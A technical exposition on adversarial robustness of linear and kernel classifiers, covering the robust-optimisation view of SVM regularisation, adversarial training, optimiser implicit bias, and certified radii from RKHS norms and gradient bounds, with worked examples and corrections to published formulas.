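When the convex hulls of the classes intersect, no hyperplane gives every training point a positive radius, so an SVM has to accept some training errors. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that in this case the SVM's penalty on the size of the weights is equivalent to training against a certain adversary.

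Their adversary moves each training input xᵢ by a perturbation δᵢ, and the sizes of all the perturbations together may not exceed a budget c. The learner picks w and b to make the total hinge loss as small as possible after the adversary has done its worst. If no hyperplane separates the training data, this problem has the same solutions as minimising

total hinge loss on the unaltered data + c‖w‖*.

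The proof fixes any w and b and compares the two quantities.

1. The adversary can add c‖w‖* to the loss. Since the data are not separable, the classifier gets at least one training point wrong. The hinge loss of that point, 1 − y·f(x), is on its sloped part, so every unit by which y·f(x) falls adds a unit of loss. Spending the whole budget on this point lowers y·f(x) by c‖w‖*.
2. The adversary can't add more. If point i receives a share cᵢ of the budget, yᵢf(xᵢ) falls by at most cᵢ‖w‖*, and the hinge loss never rises by more than y·f(x) falls. The shares add up to c, so the total rise is at most c‖w‖*.
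3. The worst-case loss and the penalised loss are therefore equal for every w and b, and whatever minimises one minimises the other.

Step 1 uses the whole budget on a single point, so the result is the same for an adversary who may alter only one training input. The penalty uses the dual norm, so an L1 penalty on the weights corresponds to an L-infinity budget and an L2 penalty to an L2 budget. The usual SVM penalises the squared L2 norm instead. Xu and colleagues note that this yields the same classifiers once the constant c is adjusted.

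When the data are separable, minimising the penalised loss and minimising the worst-case loss can give different solutions. In the two-point example with weights (1, 0), y·f(x) is 2 for both points. An L2 budget of 0.5 can lower one of these values to 1.5, where the hinge loss is still zero, but the penalty c‖w‖* is 0.5. The penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Doubling the weights leaves the worst-case loss at zero but doubles the penalty.

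The theorem doesn't give a radius for each test point, or even for each training point. With 1,000 training images and c = 10, the budget averages 0.01 per image. The equality also holds for every w and b, including those of a useless classifier, so it can't show that any particular decision is stable. A stronger penalty shrinks ‖w‖*, but it usually shrinks the scores too. An input close to the boundary has a small radius under any penalty.

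The result is easy to misread as giving each point its own budget. The introduction to *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) gives the correct formula, in which all the points share one budget, but the abstract describes an adversary who can move every training and test point within a ball of fixed radius. To cover everything a shared budget of c allows, separate budgets would have to give each of the n points a budget of c, or nc in total. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative, which is reasonable when the perturbations are noise, because noise rarely pushes every point in its worst direction at once. But someone who sends a classifier altered inputs can alter each of them by the full amount, so separate budgets describe that threat better.

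Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to kernel SVMs, where the penalty is the RKHS norm and the adversary moves the training points' images in feature space. This version is less informative about changes to the input, because a displaced point in feature space may not be the image of any input, and converting a distance there into a distance between inputs requires a further argument. The non-separability condition also fails for the Gaussian kernel, since a hyperplane in its feature space can always separate distinct training points, so for that kernel the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

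### A separate budget for every input

Adversarial training gives each training input its own budget ε and minimises the loss at the worst perturbation of each one. Neural networks need an attack to search for that perturbation, but for a two-class linear classifier we already know that it lowers y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖*. Any loss that falls as y·f(x) rises is therefore largest there, and adversarial training minimises

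sum over i of loss(yᵢf(xᵢ) − ε‖w‖*).

Adversarial training of a linear classifier replaces the score margin m of a correctly classified input with m − ε‖w‖*. When this reduced margin is positive, the input's robust radius is larger than ε. Training therefore acts on m and ‖w‖*, the same quantities that determine the exact certificate. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) uses the reduced margin to study how the choice of optimiser affects robustness.

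Adversarial training puts the term ε‖w‖* inside the loss of each example, whereas the regularised SVM adds a single c‖w‖* outside the losses. With the hinge loss, the term adds its full value to the loss of an example with y·f(x) ≤ 1, part of it when y·f(x) is between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖*, and nothing above that. If c = nε, the two objectives are equal only when every training example has y·f(x) ≤ 1. Otherwise the adversarial objective is smaller.

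Suppose there are 1,000 training points, ‖w‖* = 2 and ε = 0.1, so a perturbation can lower y·f(x) by 0.2. If 50 points have y·f(x) below 1 and the other 950 have it above 1.2, the adversary adds 50 × 0.2 = 10 to the total loss. A penalty c‖w‖* with c = nε = 100 would add 200. Setting c = 5 would match the adversary at these weights, but no fixed c matches at all weights because the number of vulnerable points changes with w.

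The two objectives can also lead to different hyperplanes on separable data. Take the points ±(2, 1) again, with L-infinity perturbations of size ε = 1. Weights of (1, 1) give a score margin of 3, and weights of (1, 0) give a margin of 2. Both margins fall to 1 under the worst perturbation, so both classifiers have zero adversarial hinge loss. Their L-infinity radii are 1.5 and 2, but adversarial training with the hinge loss doesn't distinguish between them because both radii exceed ε. Adding a small L1 penalty on the weights selects (1, 0).

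Raising ε towards 2 eliminates the weaker hyperplanes, but past 2 no hyperplane withstands the perturbation. Faghri and colleagues point out that for a large enough ε the optimal classifier predicts the more frequent label for every input. In their experiments on linear models, adversarial training found the most robust classifier only with the largest feasible ε, which is not normally known in advance. A penalty on the dual norm also found it, and needed only a sufficiently small coefficient. They add that even the right ε may not be enough, since minimizing a sum of losses can mean doing worse on one training point to gain confidence on the rest.

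*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) considers an adversary who can rearrange the training distribution as long as the average movement is at most ρ. This adversary can choose to move every point by at most ρ, so giving each point its own budget of ρ can't produce a larger worst-case loss. For a linear classifier trained with the hinge or logistic loss, the worst-case loss under the averaged budget is the ordinary average loss plus ρ‖w‖*. This holds even if the data are separable, because the adversary can split a training point and move a thousandth of it a thousand times as far, well past the flat part of the loss. A small penalised loss therefore ensures a small average loss under adversarial perturbations of up to ρ per point, but it doesn't identify which inputs are vulnerable.

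### Which hyperplane an optimiser selects

Training without any penalty or adversary also favours some hyperplanes over others. Once every training point is on its correct side, scaling up the weights always lowers the logistic loss, so on separable data the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the classifier's decisions, and the direction they converge to depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency towards particular directions its implicit bias.

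For example, if training on the points ±(2, 1) starts from zero weights, the slope of the loss with respect to the first weight is always twice the slope with respect to the second.

- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its slope, so the weights grow in the direction (2, 1).
- Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, so they grow in the direction (1, 1).
- Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope, so they grow in the direction (1, 0).

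These are the weights that are best against L2, L1 and L-infinity perturbations respectively. Faghri and colleagues show that the same pairing holds for any separable training set, using a theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues about training with the exponential loss. They checked it on synthetic data with more features than training points. Each optimiser did best against perturbations in the norm it is paired with, and the differences grew with the number of features per training point.

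Papers often name a margin after the norm of the weights, which can mislead readers. In that sense, an "L-infinity max-margin" classifier keeps the largest weight small, which protects against L1 perturbations.

Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its slope, so its steps resemble those of sign gradient descent. It also adds a small constant to the divisor for stability. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyses how this constant affects the result when every step uses the whole training set. At first Adam approaches the classifier that is best against L1 perturbations. Eventually the slopes become small compared with the constant, so the steps become proportional to the slopes and the weights turn towards the classifier that is best against L2 perturbations.

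The turn is extremely slow. If the step size shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps, the change in the steps comes after a time that grows as the square of log(1/s), where s is the stability constant. Reaching a given L2 margin larger than the L1-optimal classifiers have takes a time that grows as a power of 1/s. With the common default of s = 10⁻⁸, the squared logarithm is about 340 and 1/s is 100 million, although both time estimates omit constants that depend on the data. Most practical training runs would probably stop long before the second stage ends.

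The number of training examples used per step can also change which classifier Adam converges to. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which Adam with one example per step and no stability constant provably converges to the L2-optimal classifier, while Adam with the whole training set at each step converges to the L1-optimal one. Gradient descent keeps its L2 bias for any number of examples per step.

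Neither gradient descent nor Adam is known to favour the classifier that best resists L-infinity perturbations, the kind that the fast gradient sign method uses. Finding that classifier requires coordinate descent, an L1 penalty on the weights, or adversarial training with a suitable ε.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the optimiser's bias, though. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for an ε small enough that some hyperplane withstands it, the weights converge to the hyperplane that has the smallest norm favoured by the optimiser among those that classify every perturbed training point with a margin of at least 1. In the two-point example with L-infinity perturbations, gradient descent gives these results:

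| ε in training | Direction of the weights | L-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 1 or more, but below 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

As ε grows, the result depends more on the perturbation norm and less on the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues show that at the largest feasible ε, the best hyperplane is the same for every optimiser in this family.

They also measured the effect on synthetic data labelled by a known linear rule. When the rule depended on all the features, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in ordinary training. But in adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations with few examples, the drop in robust accuracy from training to test data was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. Coordinate descent had no advantage when the true rule used many features but each input had only a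 few non-zero ones, because a small L1 norm is then the wrong goal. Results about an optimiser's bias guarantee something only about the training points, and *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) states that they do not on their own show that one optimiser generalises better than another.

Even the way a program represents the weights can change which classifier training produces. Writing each weight as u² − v² and running gradient descent on u and v leaves the set of possible classifiers the same, but Tsilivis and colleagues show that adversarial training then tends towards weights with a small L1 norm, as coordinate descent does. Their proof covers convergence to a candidate solution but does not rule out a better one.

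### A limit that no training method can exceed

The convex hulls limit the smallest radius in a training set. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived a limit on the average radius, which applies to every linear classifier however it was trained. Suppose the two classes are equally common, their means are μ₊ and μ₋, no input has a length above M, and the classifier is wrong on a share R of inputs. Then

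average L2 radius ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂ + 4MR,

and 2MR replaces 4MR if the classifier has no offset b.

When R is zero, every input has radius y·f(x)/‖w‖₂. Averaging this radius over both classes cancels the offset and leaves ½w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/‖w‖₂, which is at most half the distance between the means. Errors weaken this limit because a misclassified input's radius is still its distance from the boundary. For example, a classifier that puts every input in one class is perfectly robust even though it misclassifies half of them.

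The same averaging works in other norms if we replace ‖w‖₂ with the dual norm. For an error-free classifier, the average L-infinity radius is at most half the largest difference between the class means in any single feature. If the classes differ only slightly in each feature, no accurate linear classifier can have a large average L-infinity radius, regardless of the number of features or the training method. In the earlier example, where each feature is +0.1 or −0.1 plus noise, this limit is 0.1, apart from a correction for errors, and the classifier that adds the features reaches it. The L2 limit is 0.1√n, which grows with the number of features n at the same rate as the typical length of the noise, √n.

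Fawzi and colleagues tested linear SVMs on handwritten 4s and 5s and on small photographs of aeroplanes and cars, after scaling every image to length 1. They compared the average attack distance with the average distance from a training image to the nearest one in the other class.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| Average attack distance | 0.08 | 0.04 |
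| Distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Half the distance between class means | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Both classifiers are easy to fool, and the class means are close together, as the theory would suggest. But the formal limit also includes the error term, which is large here. With M = 1, the limit is 0.14 + 4 × 0.048 = 0.33 for the digits and 0.06 + 4 × 0.145 = 0.64 for the photographs. The limit for the photographs is larger than the distance between the classes, so the theorem doesn't rule out a robust linear classifier with that error rate. The theorem is most informative when the classifier makes almost no mistakes.

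Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier in d dimensions tolerates random perturbations longer than its robust radius by a factor of order √d, because a random perturbation is nearly parallel to the boundary. The SVM for digits kept its decision under at least 99% of random perturbations of length 0.97 on average, about twelve times the average attack distance. Passing a random-noise test is therefore weak evidence of a large robust radius.

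The limit can be tight, as in the following artificial problem. Each image has d pixels and contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. Averaged over all positions of the line, the two classes differ only in brightness, by 2a per pixel. An error-free linear classifier can therefore have an average L2 radius of at most a√d, and the one that adds up all the pixels achieves it. With four pixels and a = 0.05, this radius is 0.1. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction by multiplying pairs of neighbouring pixels. It also makes no errors, and its radius is 0.71 for every value of a.

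## From margins in feature space to distances between inputs

A kernel classifier is linear in feature space, so the certificate for linear classifiers also holds there. The score of an input x is f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b, where φ(x) is the image of x in feature space and w is a weight vector whose length N is the RKHS norm of f without the offset b. The distance from φ(x) to the decision boundary in feature space is therefore m/N, where m = |f(x)|.

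But the adversary changes x and can move φ(x) only indirectly. To turn m/N into a certified radius for the input, we need to know how far a change in x can move φ(x). This takes two steps:

1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality for L2), the scores of two inputs x and x′ differ by at most N × D(x, x′), where D(x, x′) is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). The offset cancels because both scores contain it.
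2. Multiplying out the squared length of φ(x) − φ(x′) gives D(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), so the kernel alone determines the distance.

The decision can't change as long as D(x, x′) is below m/N. In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019) apply the inequality in step 1 to convolutional neural networks, where they can only approximate N. For a kernel classifier, we can compute N exactly, and then certifying each new input requires only its score.

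When a classifier has one score per class, the predicted class's score minus another class's score is also a kernel score, and its coefficients are the differences between the two classes' coefficients. Each of the other classes therefore has its own m, N and radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of these radii.

### Gaussian and Laplacian kernels

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γr²), where r is the L2 distance between the inputs, k(x, x) = 1 and D² = 2 − 2exp(−γr²). Setting D equal to m/N and solving for r gives

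certified radius = √(−ln(1 − m²/(2N²)) / γ).

Suppose m/N = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. Then m²/(2N²) is 0.005, −ln(0.995) is 0.00501, dividing by γ gives 0.2506, and taking the square root gives a certified L2 radius of 0.50. On a 784-pixel image, an L-infinity perturbation of size ε can have an L2 norm of up to √784 × ε = 28ε, so the certified L-infinity radius is 0.50/28, or about 0.018, which is between four and five of the 255 steps from black to white.

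When m/N is small, the radius is close to σ × m/N, where σ = 1/√(2γ) is the kernel's length scale (5 in this example). Every φ(x) has length 1, so without an offset m can't exceed N, and the certified radius can't exceed 1.18σ no matter how robust the classifier is. An offset can raise m/N above 1. Once m/N reaches √2, no perturbation of any size can change the decision, because any two inputs map to points less than √2 apart in feature space.

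For the Laplacian kernel exp(−r/σ), the same steps give

certified radius = −σ ln(1 − m²/(2N²)),

which is close to (σ/2) × (m/N)² when m/N is small. With m/N = 0.1 and σ = 10, the radius is only 0.05, compared with 1.0 for a Gaussian kernel of the same length scale. Halving m/N to 0.05 halves the Gaussian radius but cuts the Laplacian one to a quarter, about 0.0125. In L-infinity, a radius of 0.05 becomes 0.0018, which is less than half of one brightness step. On images stored with 256 brightness levels, the certificate then rules out nothing, since the smallest possible change is already larger.

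The Laplacian kernel has a sharp point at zero distance, so moving an input by a small distance r moves its image in feature space by about √(2r/σ). With σ = 10, an input move of 0.05 becomes a feature-space move of about 0.1. The ratio of feature-space distance to input distance grows without limit as r shrinks. The classifier can still be robust, because a finite sum of Laplacian kernels has a finite slope even though the feature map does not. Yadav and colleagues found well-tuned Laplacian classifiers fairly robust under attack.

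### Polynomial kernels and a check on the linear case

With a polynomial kernel, the certificate also depends on the length of the input. For k(x, z) = (x·z)^d, the image of x in feature space has L2 length ‖x‖^d. If the adversary lengthens x by r without changing its direction, the image moves straight outwards by (‖x‖ + r)^d − ‖x‖^d.

No other perturbation of size r moves the image further. At an input of length s, the feature map stretches small steps by a factor of at most d·s^(d−1). After a distance t, the perturbed input is no longer than ‖x‖ + t, and adding up the stretching from t = 0 to t = r gives exactly the outward movement. The certificate is therefore

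certified radius = (‖x‖^d + m/N)^(1/d) − ‖x‖.

For d = 2 and m/N = 10, the radius falls from 0.92 for an input of length 5 to 0.49 for length 10 and 0.25 for length 20. The radius also shrinks as the degree increases. Without an offset, m is at most N‖x‖^d. If m is a tenth of that maximum and the input has length 10, the radius is 1.0 for d = 1, 0.49 for d = 2, 0.32 for d = 3 and 0.11 for d = 9.

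For d = 1 the formula reduces to m/N, where N is the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂. This equals |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, the exact L2 radius of a linear classifier. The radius is exact because the feature space is the input space, so the adversary can make every feature-space perturbation.

A kernel of the form (x·z + c)^d with c > 0 is the kernel (x·z)^d applied to inputs with the number √c appended, so we replace ‖x‖ in the formula by √(‖x‖² + c). The resulting distance is sound but may be slightly too small, because the adversary can't change the appended number.

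*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) bounds the distance between two inputs in feature space by a function of their original distance, using the same function for all inputs. For the polynomial kernel, this requires all inputs to lie within some distance R of zero, and the bound must be loose enough to cover the longest input. An image of 784 pixels can have length 28, and at that length the degree-2 kernel stretches distances 56-fold. With m/N = 10, a uniform bound would therefore certify a distance of 10/56 = 0.18 for an image of length 10, instead of 0.49.

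### Why the bound is loose

A classifier trained on two examples shows how far the certificate can fall below the true robust radius, which we know exactly in this case. Suppose one positive and one negative training input lie 10 apart. By symmetry, their coefficients are equal and opposite, and the classifier's offset is zero. With a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, the score is positive wherever the positive input is nearer, so the decision boundary lies halfway between the two inputs. The robust radius of the positive training input is therefore 5 for either kernel and every length scale.

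| Length scale σ | m/N, Gaussian | Certified radius, Gaussian | Certified radius, Laplacian | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 3.49 | 1.22 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 4.98 | 2.32 | 5 |

All six classifiers make the same decision on every input, so the certified radii differ only because of the certificate. The certificate is nearly exact for a Gaussian kernel much wider than the distance between the examples, but it leaves most of the robust radius uncertified when the kernel is narrow. For the Laplacian kernel, it never certifies more than half the robust radius in this setup.

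The main reason is that the images of inputs occupy only a curved surface in feature space, while the certificate covers movement in every direction. For the Gaussian kernel, every image has length 1. If the classifier has no offset, the boundary point nearest to φ(x) has length √(1 − m²/N²), which is less than 1, so no perturbation of the input can reach it.

We can correct for this by measuring only to boundary points of length 1, which gives a radius of √(−ln(1 − m²/N²)/(2γ)). The improvement is tiny when m/N is small: in the example with m/N = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the radius rises from 0.5006 to 0.5013. Most of the looseness remains because the mapped inputs don't fill the unit sphere either. A 784-pixel image can change in only 784 independent directions, while the feature space has infinitely many. Near x, only the part of the weight vector along the corresponding 784 directions in feature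 space changes the score, but N is the length of the whole vector.

N is also a single number for the entire input space. Suppose the training set contains 100 pairs like the one above, all far from one another, with σ = 5. The other pairs barely affect the scores near any one pair, so the robust radius stays at about 5. But N is ten times as large, so the Gaussian certificate falls from 3.49 to 0.33. A complicated boundary in one region therefore reduces the certified radius everywhere.

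Hein and Andriushchenko raise a related objection to using the RKHS norm as a penalty, because for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the norm also penalises higher-order derivatives of the score, which they consider irrelevant to robustness. A classifier whose score has a small gradient but large higher-order derivatives can therefore have a large N.

*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) measures the looseness on 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers, each with 100 handwritten digits as centres and random coefficients. It compares the slope limit implied by N with a tighter one based on gradients. The limit from N was considerably higher, though the difference shrank as the length scale grew, as it does in the two-point example.

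Part of the difference they measured may come from their formula. They multiply N by the larger of 1/σ and 1 because they follow *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, whose theory requires a factor of at least 1, but the Gaussian kernel needs only 1/σ. For σ = 5, their formula would certify a radius of 0.1 where the exact calculation gives 0.5. They set σ to the median distance between inputs, which is well above 1 for images of digits, so the formula as printed exaggerates how loose the RKHS-norm certificate is.

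### A feature-space margin has no scale of its own

The two-point table also shows why a wide margin in feature space can be misleading. As σ rises from 1 to 50, the feature-space distance m/N falls from 0.71 to 0.10, while the certified input radius rises from 0.76 to 4.98. Choosing the kernel with the widest feature-space margin would therefore give the smallest certificate.

The input distance that corresponds to a given m/N depends on γ. If we multiply every input by 10 and divide γ by 100, the kernel values, trained coefficients, scores and N stay the same, but all input distances, including the robust radius, become ten times as large. For m/N = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.05 with γ = 2, 0.50 with γ = 0.02 and 5.0 with γ = 0.0002.

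A very narrow kernel can separate any training set with a wide margin because it gives every pair of distinct inputs a similarity close to zero. Suppose there are 100 training inputs, with coefficients of +1 for the positive ones and −1 for the negative ones. Every training input then gets a score of the right sign and size 1. Since N is √100 = 10, m/N is 0.1 for all of them, even if the labels are random. Narrowing the kernel further leaves m/N at 0.1 but shrinks the certified radius towards zero.

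In the limit, the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Xu and colleagues give this kernel as an example that cannot generalise, since the SVM returns the sign of b on every input outside the training set. The feature-space margin is still positive, but any change to an input, however small, moves its image by √2. A feature-space margin therefore gives a guarantee about inputs only when D(x, x′) shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x, and the certified radius depends on how fast it shrinks.

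### Training against feature-space perturbations

Training can target m/N directly by letting the adversary move each φ(x) by up to τ in any direction. The worst case has a closed form, as in adversarial training of a linear classifier. It lowers y·f(x) by τN, so the hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + τN).

Wu, Hu and Gu proposed a training method of this kind, adv-SVM, in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (2021). To cover input perturbations of L2 size ε, they set the budget for the Gaussian kernel to √(2 − 2exp(−γε²)), the exact feature-space distance between two inputs ε apart. The theorem they rely on gives only an upper bound, although they describe the resulting problem as equivalent to adversarial training on the inputs. Yadav and colleagues call this bound "often over-conservative".

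The published formula also has the wrong sign. It subtracts the budget times N from the hinge loss instead of adding it, and the update rule for the coefficients has the same error. If the experiments used that rule, the training perturbations made classification easier instead of harder.

The reported gains are mostly modest. On photographs of cars and trucks, adv-SVM raised accuracy from 63.3% to 66.0% under a ten-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and from 47.3% to 50.6% under a stronger attack. Guessing would get about 50%. On handwritten 0s and 4s, it raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 89.4% to 95.0%. Given the sign error, these results are weak evidence for the method.

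Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, develop the idea for regression, where the aim is to predict a number y instead of a class. They minimise the average over the training examples of the largest squared error that any feature-space perturbation of length at most τ can cause. That largest error has an exact formula:

(|y − f(x)| + τN)².

A perturbation v of norm at most τ changes the prediction by its inner product with the weight vector. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this change is at most τN in absolute value, where N is the norm of the weight vector. The adversary reaches this maximum by moving φ(x) a distance τ along the weight vector or in the opposite direction, whichever takes the prediction further from y. The resulting training problem is convex and doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation, whereas searching for the worst perturbation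 of the input is generally intractable.

Multiplying out the square gives the ordinary squared error plus 2τN|y − f(x)| plus τ²N². Kernel ridge regression already has the squared error and a penalty on N², so only the middle term is new. It penalises N more heavily when the predictions are poor. Ribeiro and colleagues solve the problem by running kernel ridge regression repeatedly, reweighting the examples each time. Each run takes about as much computation as ordinary ridge regression, and a few runs are usually enough.

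#### Which input perturbations the training covers

If every allowed input perturbation δ moves the image of x in feature space by at most τ, so that D(x, x + δ) ≤ τ, the feature-perturbed objective is an upper bound on the input-perturbed one. This is because the allowed feature perturbations include every shift that an allowed input perturbation can cause. The bound holds for every function f in the kernel's function space, including badly trained ones.

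Ribeiro and colleagues provide a table of input perturbations that meet this condition for each kernel, but only its linear row is right as printed. For the three kernels based on distance, the proof uses D² where it should use D, so the limits contain τ instead of τ². The corrected limits are the certified radii derived above with τ in place of m/N. (Their "Laplacian" kernel uses L1 distance, and they call the L2 version "exponential".)

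| Kernel | Norm of δ | Limit as printed | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x·z | L2 | τ | τ |
| exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂²) | L2 | √(ln(2/(2 − τ)) / γ) | √(ln(2/(2 − τ²)) / γ) |
| exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂) | L2 | ln(2/(2 − τ)) / γ | ln(2/(2 − τ²)) / γ |
| exp(−γ‖x − z‖₁) | L1 | ln(2/(2 − τ)) / γ | ln(2/(2 − τ²)) / γ |
| (1 + x·z)^d | L2 | Cτ^(1/d) | (A^d + τ)^(1/d) − A, with A = √(1 + ‖x‖₂²) |

The difference matters for small budgets. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the printed limit for the Gaussian kernel is 1.60 and the correct one is 0.50. For the other two distance-based kernels, the printed limit is 2.56 and the correct one is 0.25. Using the printed values as a guarantee would therefore overstate the limit about threefold for the Gaussian kernel and tenfold for the other two.

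The polynomial row has a different problem. Its proof shows that every perturbation that moves the image by at most τ is shorter than the limit, but the guarantee requires the converse. For example, when d = 1, the image moves exactly as far as the input, so the limit should be τ, but C is greater than 1 for every non-zero input. The corrected entry in the table comes from the polynomial certificate above, with c = 1.

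#### Results under attack

The experiments don't depend on the faulty table because Ribeiro and colleagues set τ directly in feature space and then attacked the inputs. One task was to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from eight measurements. The researchers scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in age that a model explains. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions make it negative.

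| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, size 0.1 | L-infinity attack, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature perturbations, τ shrinking as 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, τ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, τ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, L2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, L-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

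With τ = 0.01, training against feature perturbations greatly improved the results under the larger attacks and made them almost no worse on unaltered data. With τ = 0.1, it gave the best result under the strongest attack, but R² on unaltered data fell by a third. At an attack size of 0.01, most methods performed nearly equally.

More surprisingly, feature-space training beat training on perturbed inputs, even though the attacks were on the inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space objective is easier to optimise. That is plausible, since the models trained on perturbed inputs scored almost the same as plain ridge regression, which suggests the training barely worked. An exact solution of the input-perturbed problem would have the lowest worst-case error on the training set at the perturbation size used in training. The experiment used an approximate solution, found by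 300 passes through the data with the Adam optimiser, so a better one might reverse the result.

The default budget, which shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, is meant for unaltered data. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that a budget of this size gives good error bounds without knowledge of the noise level. Setting the penalty in ridge regression equally well requires that knowledge. On their regression datasets, the default matched or beat ridge regression with a penalty tuned on held-out data. It did less well on an artificial target function with sharp jumps, where its error with one of the smoother kernels fell as n^(−0.37), compared with n^(−0.63) for tuned ridge regression.

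## Certificates from bounds on the gradient

The RKHS-norm certificate is loose because it also covers movements in feature space that no change to the input can cause. A more direct approach is to bound how steeply the score changes with the input. The gradient ∇f(y) lists the slopes of the score at y, one for each input coordinate. Its dual norm is the fastest rate at which a small perturbation of y can change the score. For a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, but for a kernel classifier it varies from input to input, so a certificate needs an upper bound on its dual norm.

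If the dual norm of the gradient never exceeds L, a perturbation of size r changes the score by at most L·r. The decision therefore can't change within a radius of |f(x)|/L. The smallest L that holds for all inputs is the global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard L2 result that, on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm.

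### Two centres on a line

Consider a Gaussian-kernel classifier with one-dimensional inputs, γ = 1 and two training inputs, at 0 and 3:

f(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²)

At x = 0 the score is 1 − exp(−9) = 0.9999. The score is positive wherever 0 is the nearer centre, so the decision changes at x = 1.5 and the robust radius is 1.5.

For the RKHS-norm certificate, N² = 2 − 2exp(−9), so N is 1.414 and the score divided by N is 0.707. The formula for the Gaussian kernel then gives √(−ln 0.75), or 0.54.

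For the gradient certificate, the slope is

f′(x) = −2x·exp(−x²) + 2(x − 3)·exp(−(x − 3)²).

Between the centres, both terms of the slope are negative, so their sizes add. The slope is steepest near x = 0.74 and, by symmetry, near x = 2.26, where its size is 0.883. The certified radius is 0.9999/0.883 = 1.13, about twice the RKHS-norm radius.

The RKHS norm N guarantees only that the slope is at most N√(2γ) = 2.00, where √(2γ) is the largest factor by which the Gaussian feature map stretches distances. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) derives an exact formula for this factor for a family of kernels. The exact factor doesn't make the bound tight, because the certificate still multiplies it by N.

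The gradient certificate is less than 1.5 because it is computed as if the slope were at its steepest all the way to the boundary. The average slope between 0 and 1.5 is only 0.667.

The improvement can be larger for the Laplacian kernel. Its feature map stretches small distances by a factor that grows without limit as the distance shrinks, but the kernel exp(−r/σ) itself has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, even though it has no gradient at its centre. The table below uses the earlier pair of training inputs, which are 10 apart and have a robust radius of 5.

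| Length scale σ | Gaussian, RKHS norm | Gaussian, gradient | Laplacian, RKHS norm | Laplacian, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.65 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 3.56 | 1.22 | 3.81 |
| 50 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 2.32 | 4.98 |

### The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko

Hein and Andriushchenko proved a version that needs to bound the gradient only near the input. It applies to any classifier with continuously differentiable scores. Let c be the predicted class, and let G_j(R) be the largest dual norm of ∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y) over all inputs y within a distance R of x. Then

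certified radius = max over R > 0 of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R) }.

The proof follows the scores along a straight line:

1. Suppose a perturbation δ of size at most R lets rival j catch up. Between x and x + δ, the lead f_c − f_j falls from its starting value to zero or below. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the size of that fall is the integral of the slope along the line.
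2. By Hölder's inequality, the lead falls along the line at a rate of at most ‖δ‖ × G_j(R), so ‖δ‖ must be at least (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/G_j(R).
3. G_j(R) covers only inputs within R of x, so the argument can't certify a radius larger than R. This explains the cap.
4. Every choice of R gives a valid radius, so we can use the best one.

As R grows, the cap rises, while the ratio falls or stays the same because G_j(R) cannot decrease. The best R is where the cap equals the ratio, and a binary search finds it. For a linear classifier, G_j does not depend on R, and the theorem gives the exact radius.

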